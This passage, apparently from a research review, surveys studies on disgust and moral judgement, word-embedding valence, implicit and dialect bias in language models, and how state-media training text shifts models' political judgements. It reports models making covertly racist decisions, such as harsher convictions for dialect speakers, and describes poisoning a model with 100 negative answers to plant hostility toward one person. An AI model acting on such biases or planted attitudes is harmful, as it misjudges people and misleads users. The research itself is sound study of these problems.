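| All 50 | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) |
| 31 published | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) |
| Published, after correction for publication bias | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10) |

The correction assumes that small studies, whose results are imprecise, would scatter evenly above and below the average if researchers published all of them. Among the published disgust studies, too many small ones had large positive effects. The procedure estimated that ten studies were missing from the other side of the average, added them, and recalculated the average. This can be misleading, because small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as inducing stronger disgust. But the average of the unpublished studies, which needed no correction, was also close to zero.

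Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 would account for only about 0.3% of the variation in people's verdicts. A two-group experiment would need roughly 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The early experiments had a small fraction of that number. Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound, because disapproval of the experimenter or of people in the films may have inflated it.

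They found a somewhat larger effect on verdicts about neutral acts (d = 0.21), but this came from only 13 results, and the unpublished ones again showed no significant effect. Jylkkä, Härkönen and Hyönä (2020) later reported no such effect in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*.

People who are easily disgusted do tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. This correlation is much better established than the experimental effect, but it does not show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more dog mess and body odour because they are alert to others' failures of hygiene. Political conservatism could also contribute to both traits.

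### The bitter drink

The meta-analysis left open the possibility that disgusting smells and tastes affect moral verdicts, since they had produced larger effects than disgusting pictures. One of the largest effects came from an experiment that Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz published in 2011. Their participants drank a bitter herbal tonic, a sweet punch or water, and then judged the six wrongful acts from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. Among the 54 people analysed, the bitter drink made verdicts harsher by d = 1.09 compared with water and by 1.22 compared with punch, which are very large effects for such a mild intervention.

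Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies in the United States and Europe. Participants rated the tonic 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. Yet their average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. Across the combined studies, the tonic had no significant effect compared with either drink, and both effects were significantly smaller than any that the original experiment could reasonably have detected.

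In a separate analysis of participants who had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, verdicts were harsher after the tonic than after water (72.4 against 67.9), a statistically significant difference. Verdicts were almost as harsh after the sweet drink (72.2), which these participants did not find disgusting. The difference between tonic and water could support the affect-as-information hypothesis, since it appeared among the people least likely to suspect the drink. However, given the sweet drink result, Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that if the drinks had any effect, it may have come from drinking something with a flavour.

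Schnall's laboratory maintains, on the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality* page, that other researchers have replicated and extended its work. Some researchers still report effects, but the pattern varies. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 36 students judged cruel acts more harshly near a fishy smell than near a strawberry one, but the smells made no difference to their verdicts on acts such as drinking urine. A common theory predicts the reverse, because it ties disgust to judgements of purity. Ghelfi and colleagues cite a replication by Johnson and co-workers (2016) that found no evidence that disgust affects mainly people who are attentive to their bodies. Overall, this research gives little reason to think that a passing feeling of disgust changes moral verdicts by more than a trivial amount.

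### Emotional news about strangers

A smell in the room is unrelated to the person being judged, and the feeling it causes soon fades. Readers of news, however, remember who it was about. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020) tested whether people discount emotional news when they distrust its source.

Thirty participants in Germany saw the faces of 24 strangers on what looked like real news websites. Each face appeared with a headline describing good, bad or neutral social behaviour. Half of the faces appeared on the sites of outlets that students had rated as credible in an earlier survey, such as *Tagesschau*, and half on the sites of outlets they had rated poorly, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The researchers rotated the pairing of faces with headlines and outlets across participants. Participants saw each page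 five times. After a 15-minute break, they rated how likeable each person was and then, with only the face on screen, how negative or positive they judged the person to be.

Bad headlines lowered likeability by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, and good ones raised it by about 0.8. Later judgements of the person followed the same pattern. Before collecting the data, Baum and Abdel Rahman had predicted that distrust would weaken these effects, but they found no sign of this. On their statistical model's log-odds scale, a bad headline shifted judgements by −8.4 if it came from a trusted outlet and by −8.1 if it came from a distrusted one. For good headlines, the shifts were 4.9 and 5.0. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest influence of the source. Its margin of error is consistent with distrust weakening the effect of bad headlines by up to about 30%, but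 not with distrust cancelling it.

Participants clearly knew the difference between the outlets, because they rated them about three points apart on a five-point scale of trustworthiness. They may have forgotten which headline came from which outlet, or remembered and ignored it, and the experiment does not show which. The instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers told participants to use the information they had read when judging the person, which makes the task partly a memory test. However, they gave no such instruction for likeability, and the source made no difference there either.

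An earlier experiment by Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) used statements that themselves expressed doubt, such as "He allegedly bullied his trainee." Baum and Abdel Rahman report that participants understood these claims might be untrue, but their judgements of the person still followed the emotional content.

It is reasonable to be somewhat influenced by a doubtful source. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trusted newspaper is 20 times as likely to report bullying when it happened as when it did not, and that a tabloid is only twice as likely. Readers of either should think worse of the accused, but readers of the trusted paper should change their opinion much more. Being influenced equally by both is therefore hard to justify.

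### A feeling in the room and a fact about the person

The experimental evidence that emotional information about a person influences later judgements is firmer than the evidence that unrelated disgust does, even though the studies of emotional information come from one research group and used small samples. Their effects were large and appeared on both measures in the news experiment, while the average effect of disgust shrank towards zero as researchers ran larger studies and uncovered unpublished ones. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports another case in which a feeling about a person affects how people judge that person's morality.

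But the disgust experiments asked for verdicts on acts, whereas Baum and Abdel Rahman measured liking and a general judgement of the person, and never asked how wrong the reported behaviour was. A headline about bullying also describes different behaviour from a neutral one, so their experiment tests how people use doubtful facts and cannot isolate the effect of emotional wording. Isolating it would require telling one group that a man "criticised" his trainee and another that he "savaged" the trainee, with the rest of the report making clear that he did the same thing in both cases.

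Like the headlines, the water tariff articles connect the emotion with the thing that people will later judge, and like the smell, their adjectives "wretched" and "dismal" allege no particular wrongdoing. The nearest experiment on people, which David and Olatunji published in 2011 and Landy and Goodwin summarise, used evaluative conditioning to make participants feel disgust at the harmless word "part". Participants then judged moral transgressions in stories, half of which contained the word. It made no difference to how wrong they thought the acts were. This is a single study, and "part" was only a word in the stories, not the act under judgement, so it leaves open whether conditioning a dislike of the act itself would have changed participants' verdicts.

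## Good and bad associations learned from word patterns

When people come to like something through pairing, it is hard to rule out that they noticed the pairing and drew a conclusion from it. Word embeddings, which are older and much simpler than language models, avoid this difficulty. An *embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) gives the example of "purse", whose vector is closer to that of "handbag" than to that of "airplane". The program uses no definitions or pictures, so any valence in a word's vector must come from the neighbouring words.

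### Measuring valence in an embedding

Researchers compare two vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

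A positive score means the word is closer to the pleasant words. Real vectors often contain 300 numbers, but in an invented example with only two, "tariff" has the vector (0.8, −0.6).

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to "tariff" |
|---|---|---|
| gift (pleasant) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |
| happy (pleasant) | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| failure (unpleasant) | (0, −1) | 0.60 |
| bitter (unpleasant) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 |

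These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For "bitter", that is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The pleasant words average 0.40 and the unpleasant ones 0.78, so "tariff" scores 0.40 − 0.78 = −0.38.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this score to build the *Word Embedding Association Test*, modelled on the Implicit Association Test. It compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes the effect size as the difference between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all target words. To check whether chance could explain the difference, researchers reshuffle the words between the sets many times and see how often a difference that large appears.

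Caliskan and her co-workers used embeddings trained on 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). In these embeddings, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later found the same with a larger list of words. Male terms such as "brother" and "grandfather" were also closer to words about science than female terms were. The size of these associations is less certain than their existence, because Ethayarajh and co-workers proved in 2019 that the test used to measure them systematically overestimates bias.

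A word's valence in an embedding comes from word patterns alone, but many of those patterns exist because writers asserted something. A text may state that wasps are horrible or mention them in a story about a ruined picnic, and both sentences move the vector for "wasp" in the same direction. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) makes the related objection that the test measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. An embedding also can't easily represent the good done by a tariff that "ended years of wretched shortages". It is close to the purely associative learner that some psychologists have proposed as part of the human mind.

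Some words pick up positive or negative associations from the words they usually appear with, without anyone intending it. People write about causing damage and illness more often than about causing joy, and they write about restoring peace and health. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes work by Hauser and Schwarz in which people rated "cause" and "restore" as neutral when asked, but on implicit measures responded to "cause" as somewhat negative and "restore" as somewhat positive.

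### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts tested whether different texts about the same subjects give words different valences. They compared embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government has blocked since 2015, with embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that reviews edits before publication. On sensitive subjects, Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources. Another research team had trained both sets with the same algorithm.

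For each concept, Yang and Roberts measured how closely a group of related words was associated with two lists of positive and negative terms. One list reflected the themes of Communist Party propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other came from a general dictionary of good and bad words. They then used each embedding to build classifiers that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the classifiers on the same 2,642 hand-labelled headlines, so only the embeddings differed, and tested them on thousands of other headlines containing the target words.

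| Concept | Difference on propaganda words | Difference on general good and bad words | Difference in headline sentiment, for three types of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 | −0.13*, −0.06*, −0.04* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56* | −0.08*, −0.05*, −0.04 |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 | −0.13*, −0.07*, −0.05* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* | 0.03, 0.01, 0.03 |
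| Figures the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* | 0.06*, 0.06*, 0.06* |

A negative number means the Baidu Baike version was less favourable, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. The first two columns of numbers are effect sizes, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large.

The Baidu Baike embeddings put democracy closer to negative words than the Wikipedia embeddings did on both lists. Freedom differed only on the propaganda list, so Baidu Baike linked it more strongly than Wikipedia did with disorder, but not with bad things in general. Yet all three Baidu Baike classifiers rated headlines about freedom more negatively. The Party had the largest differences in association, but its headline ratings did not differ significantly. A classifier averages the vectors of all the words in a headline, so one word's good or bad associations may have little effect on the rating.

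Overall accuracy hardly depended on the encyclopedia. The best type of classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in how the two versions treated headlines about freedom. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One Baidu Baike classifier labelled it negative, whereas the Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive.

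This comparison does not meet the strict test of carry-over, because the encyclopedias differ in facts as well as tone. Baidu Baike has no page on the June 4th Incident of 1989, for example. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate censorship from other differences between the two sites. Their experiment still shows that the choice of training text can change how a system evaluates a political concept, even when the examples that teach it the task stay the same.

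### Word tests for chat models

Those classifiers had no post-training to correct them. Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, and this works well on standard tests. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports that when GPT-4 was asked ambiguous questions about people from different groups, it replied 98% of the time that it had too little information.

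Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a less direct test. They listed words such as "wedding" and "office" and told the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is the share of home words the model gives to Julia, plus the share of office words it gives to Ben, minus 1. A model that gave Julia three of seven home words and Ben six of seven office words would score 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Complete agreement with the stereotype scores 1, and an even division scores 0. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

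But a model's answers can reflect a stereotype without showing that the model judges people by it. The prompt offers two names and no way to decline, and only a stereotype connects either name with a wedding. A person who rejected the stereotype might guess the purpose of the exercise and fill in the list the same way. "Black" and "white" also have a long history as colour metaphors, which may explain some of the bias, since it was weaker when the prompts used African names instead. Bai and colleagues partly accept the objection and would not necessarily want a model to score zero, since it might then be unable to recognise stereotypes.

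Jessica Hullman adds in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that some associations between groups and activities are useful information. She expects that more women than men do yoga, at least in Western countries, and would want a model to reflect that. In a retest from November 2026, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to study Straattaal, a Dutch street variety with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and Papiamento (*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*). The models consistently linked its vocabulary with people from a migration background, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Straattaal did emerge among migrant communities, so a well-informed model with no prejudice could give the same answers.

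Apsel and Jones found in February 2026 that the score can depend on whether a model reasons in writing before it answers. On fifteen of Bai and colleagues' stereotypes, reasoning reduced the average for Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. The average for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

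Apsel and Jones also tested words like "cause" and words like "restore". When asked directly, the models rated both groups as roughly neutral, though a comparison of only eight words could easily have missed a difference. In the word test, models without reasoning tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant terms and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to this. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from post-training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". If so, a good or bad association that a model has learned for a water tariff might also survive reasoning, because post-training doesn't cover tariffs either.

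### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues tested whether models act on the stereotypes they have learned by asking each model to write short profiles of two people and then assign one of two roles to each. GPT-4 tended to suggest Ben for a workshop on management and Julia for one on weddings. It was more likely to recommend a White candidate for an executive post and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the bias was weaker than in the word lists.

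The workshop task does little to answer the objection, because the model may be guessing which topic each person would prefer. In a better task, a Black child and a White child enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which of them must draw something "painful" and which something "joyful". Knowing that a stereotype exists gives the model no reason to assign the painful subject to the Black child. But the model still has to choose between two arrangements with no relevant information. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, the bias shrank. GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100%.

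To link associations with decisions, researchers had GPT-4 do a word list task and then a decision task. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when the model scored 1 on the word list as when it scored 0. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the model may simply have kept its second answer consistent with its first.

### Dialect and judgements of speakers

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models' associations with African American English without naming any group. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of different adjectives as the next word. Each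 tweet and its translation have the same meaning, so if an adjective is more probable after the tweet, the dialect must be responsible.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the same study, lists GPT-4's strongest associations. These were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when the prompt mentioned African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" when only the dialect was present. Training with human feedback seems to have improved only the first list. GPT-3.5, which had that training, showed more favourable associations than GPT-3 when race was named, but no significant improvement when only the dialect was present.

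Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which a statement by the defendant was the only evidence. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for statements in African American English and 62.1% for statements in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose the death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These figures combine the translated pairs with unrelated tweets in each dialect, so differences in subject matter may have contributed to the gaps, although the two kinds of text gave similar results overall.

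Deciding a trial is closer to making a moral judgement than associating words in a list is, and these prompts contain no group name that could evoke a stereotype. But the experiment compares the probabilities of words such as "convicted" and "acquitted", and a model could favour "convicted" because it predicts what a prejudiced court would do. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the association comes from web text that mocks the dialect. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without such text.

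Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, repeated the comparison on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both varieties with the same content. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the dialect version professional and 31 points less likely to call its writer worth hiring. They were 15 points more likely to call it angry and 9 points more likely to call it toxic.

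The finding on professional tone could reflect only knowledge of convention, since many workplaces do expect standard English. The findings on anger and toxicity are harder to explain this way, because someone who knew the stereotype but rejected it would give both versions of a message the same label. A moderation system that used the models' labels would treat the two writers differently. The hiring result is also hard to dismiss, because both versions described the same person and all 19 models were less favourable to the dialect version.

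A model can retain a negative association with a group and still favour that group in its decisions. In Törnberg's other experiment, only the person's name varied. Models were 6 points less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined than people with White names, but 3 points more likely to call them hireable. For Arab names, the advantage in hireability was almost 8 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors most often check for.

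The size of the gap also depends on how the question is asked. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three older or smaller models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. Naming the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons often widened the gap further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' results would suggest. Evidently, post-training does not always prevent bias against a group when the prompt names its dialect.

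Unfamiliar wording may explain part of the effect on adjective probabilities. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on four varieties of English in prompts about tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives, but only modestly more than a trivial change such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". In the roommate prompts, Pidgin raised the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, which is inconsistent with a coherent opinion of the speaker. Varieties that were harder for the models to predict also tended to have stronger negative associations.

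Other results in the same study do look like stereotypes. Pidgin made "corrupt" about 68% more probable for a tenant, and African American English made "shady" about 74% more probable for a neighbour. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against unusual wording could not adequately explain their results. Unfamiliarity explains Törnberg's yes-or-no answers even less well, because confusion alone would not account for all 19 models judging the writer to be angrier.

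## State media in training text and judgements of governments

To compare two Chinese encyclopedias, Yang and Roberts tested simple classifiers on news headlines. Both later joined a larger team to study full language models. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already affect what models write about them, because government-controlled news becomes training text. They present six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries, and acknowledge that each result alone has other possible explanations.

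### Official text in an open corpus

China's central government sometimes directs newspapers to print articles it has scripted. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection *state-coordinated media*.

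They compared this collection with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages. They used cosine similarity, as in the embedding studies, but applied it to five-word sequences. A page that shares no such sequence with an official article scores 0, and an exact copy scores 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and one saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

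More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched official articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and most shared only some passages with an official article. Official wording therefore reaches a model through many sites with no apparent link to its source.

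The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because it includes official text copied to any site, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia itself. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

State media can make up a larger share of the text in languages with little other web content. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large open corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. These figures include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, state media never exceeded about 0.6% of pages, but the share of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last steep rise probably happened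 because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, which can shift a corpus towards government-controlled media even if governments publish no more than before.

### Phrases that commercial models reproduce

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it in their models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending required edits to less than 40% of the characters.

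The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. The researchers found that the openings of state-coordinated phrases had a wider variety of endings in the corpus, which should make them harder to guess, so the models had probably seen this material in training. The test does not show that the material affected their judgements, since a model can memorise a government's slogans without judging that government more favourably.

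### Continued pretraining on scripted news

To test for an effect on judgements, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
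- web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers then gave every copy the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each copy's answer about half the time.

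After only 6,400 training examples, the copy trained on scripted news won almost 80% of the comparisons. Non-scripted news had a smaller effect, and general web text the smallest. A win rate shows how often answers differ but not by how much, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate answers individually, and scripted news again had the largest effect. Some differences were substantial. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on web text still called China an autocracy, whereas the copy trained on scripted news called it a democratic country.

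The three sets of documents make it possible to separate several explanations.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and no extra pretraining | The effect of reading more Chinese | Everything that Chinese web pages contain, including their authors' opinions |
| Non-scripted news and web text | The effect of newspapers under state control | Subjects, style and the facts that newspapers may print |
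| Scripted and non-scripted news | The effect of the government's own scripts | The events covered, the claims made and the wording |

The comparison between scripted and non-scripted news is the most informative because neither the Chinese language nor general newspaper style can explain the gap. The gap probably understates the total effect of state control, since the non-scripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers and had to satisfy the censors.

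### Framing, selection and assertion

A government can influence a model's judgements through the facts it selects, the outright claims it makes or the approving words it uses. Only the approving words are evaluative framing in the narrow sense, and the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of the other two.

The researchers matched articles by topic using categories as broad as local politics or business and finance, and they say that this does not remove all differences in subject matter. A scripted article about a successful campaign against poverty could be paired with a non-scripted one about a disputed local budget. A model trained on many articles like the first might praise the government because its training text described more successes, even if every article used neutral language.

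Explicit claims in the training text could also explain the result. Official Chinese media often describe the country's political system as a form of democracy, and a model trained on many such statements can repeat them without being influenced by their tone. The answer that China is a democratic country looks more like a learned claim than an effect of positive tone.

Li and colleagues' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state media shows how hard it is to separate these influences in real news. They extracted factual statements from English-language articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained statements only from Russian outlets, largely because those outlets published about 50 times as many articles. Both sides covered Crimea, but a Russian outlet wrote that it "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. These verbs differ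 in tone, but they also imply different things about who acted and whether the change was legitimate.

Censorship also shapes training text by keeping some material from being published, which leaves no wording to examine. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a ban on criticising the government leaves less criticism for a model to learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, makes a similar argument for filtering Russian text on certain topics. It argues that Russian law had suppressed alternatives to the official view, so the apparent agreement online did not reflect a real consensus.

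The pretraining experiment is therefore good evidence that state-scripted text, with its facts, claims and praise together, makes a model judge a government more favourably. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of praise alone. Researchers could help settle this by training another copy of the model on the same scripted articles rewritten in neutral language. Any part of the favourable shift that disappeared would be due to the wording.

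### How far the effect spread

Training on scripted news changed answers about China much more than answers about other countries, so it did not simply make the model more positive about governments. The effect on answers about China was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. In that order, these languages share fewer and fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also shifted, but less.

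The shift differs between languages, which suggests that the favourable associations belong partly to particular words. If training had only given China a more positive valence, one might expect a similar shift in every language. The difference is also compatible with a persona, because the model may have learned that people who write about China in Chinese tend to write like official newspapers.

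Waight and colleagues found similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The effect weakened when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so post-training in the language of the question may offset some of what a model learned in pretraining. They also warn that they trained their copies on the scripted news after all the other pretraining text. Models tend to retain recent material better, so the same articles might have less influence if they were scattered through an ordinary pretraining run.

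### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers could not change how commercial models were trained, but they could use the language pattern to examine them. If state media influences these models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In a preregistered test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and the other in English. The researchers translated one answer in each pair to hide its original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Results in this second group varied by question, with the Chinese answer clearly more favourable on some and clearly less favourable on others.

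Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges, which let them test four commercial models on 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings made little difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese media cover those governments favourably.

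Real users' questions produced the same pattern. The researchers took 822 Chinese prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

These audits cannot identify the cause as precisely as the pretraining experiment can. The training text includes Chinese speakers' own writing, and they may on average think better of their government than English speakers do, for reasons unrelated to official scripts. Companies may also post-train their models differently across languages.

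### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Much of the text in such a language should therefore come from one country's media. The researchers asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries' political systems, institutions and leaders, both in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

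In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language either differed little from those in English or tended to be less favourable, which may reflect the demand for negative stories where newspapers compete. Both answers concern the same government, so its record alone cannot explain a difference between languages.

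Waight and colleagues stress that the result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online and how openly they criticise officials. The researchers also asked models about the United States and China in each national language. The answers generally did not follow the same pattern, which ruled out the explanation that languages from less free countries make models more positive about all governments. Those languages did, however, produce somewhat more favourable answers about China.

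All six studies are limited because the researchers could identify only part of the text that governments influence, and because nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media.

Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the tests on newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to English, where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models had also memorised far more of the state-coordinated phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, so a model with a small gap between languages may still reflect official influence.

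### One hundred answers about one person

State media contains a large amount of text about many subjects. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' attitude to a single celebrity, called Entity-X, with very little text. They wrote 100 questions and negative answers about this person and mixed them with 100 questions and answers on unrelated subjects, where the sentiment of the answers varied. They then fine-tuned four open models on the mixture.

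GPT-4o-mini then rated the models' answers to new questions from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Answers about the celebrity averaged between 2.0 and 2.4, depending on the model, while answers on other subjects averaged between 3.4 and 3.8. The questions covered subjects such as music and fashion and contained no trigger word. The models often added phrases such as "supposedly influential" and brought up old controversies that the question had not mentioned.

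These gaps of 1.0 to 1.8 points compare the celebrity with other subjects after training. They may exaggerate the change that training caused, because Llama 3.1 already tended to describe this person negatively before fine-tuning. However, Min and colleagues report that neither the original models nor models trained on shuffled data behaved like the fine-tuned ones, and that answers on unrelated subjects hardly changed. They call the new attitude stable because it appeared consistently across questions, but their main results include no test of whether it would survive further training.

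The experiment shows that a small dataset can change how a model talks about one person, but it does not test carry-over. The training answers were themselves negative judgements of the celebrity, which is the kind of answer the researchers later measured. A model trained on the tariff articles would instead have to produce a verdict on fairness that was not in its training text.

### Political content and models' stances

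Training text also contains political opinions that nobody planted. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared these opinions with the stances of the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify a sample of documents from each family's training text. Documents with a political leaning made up about 5.4% of the pretraining text on average, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

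For each of eight policy issues, such as stricter limits on migration, they calculated the stance of the training text as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents supported a policy and 100 opposed it, the score would be 0.5. They measured the models' stances on the same issues with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, asking about each statement in 72 different wordings and sampling 30 answers to each.

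Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the training text and the model was 0.88. For the OLMo 3 base model, it was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the dataset, so the agreement existed before post-training. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

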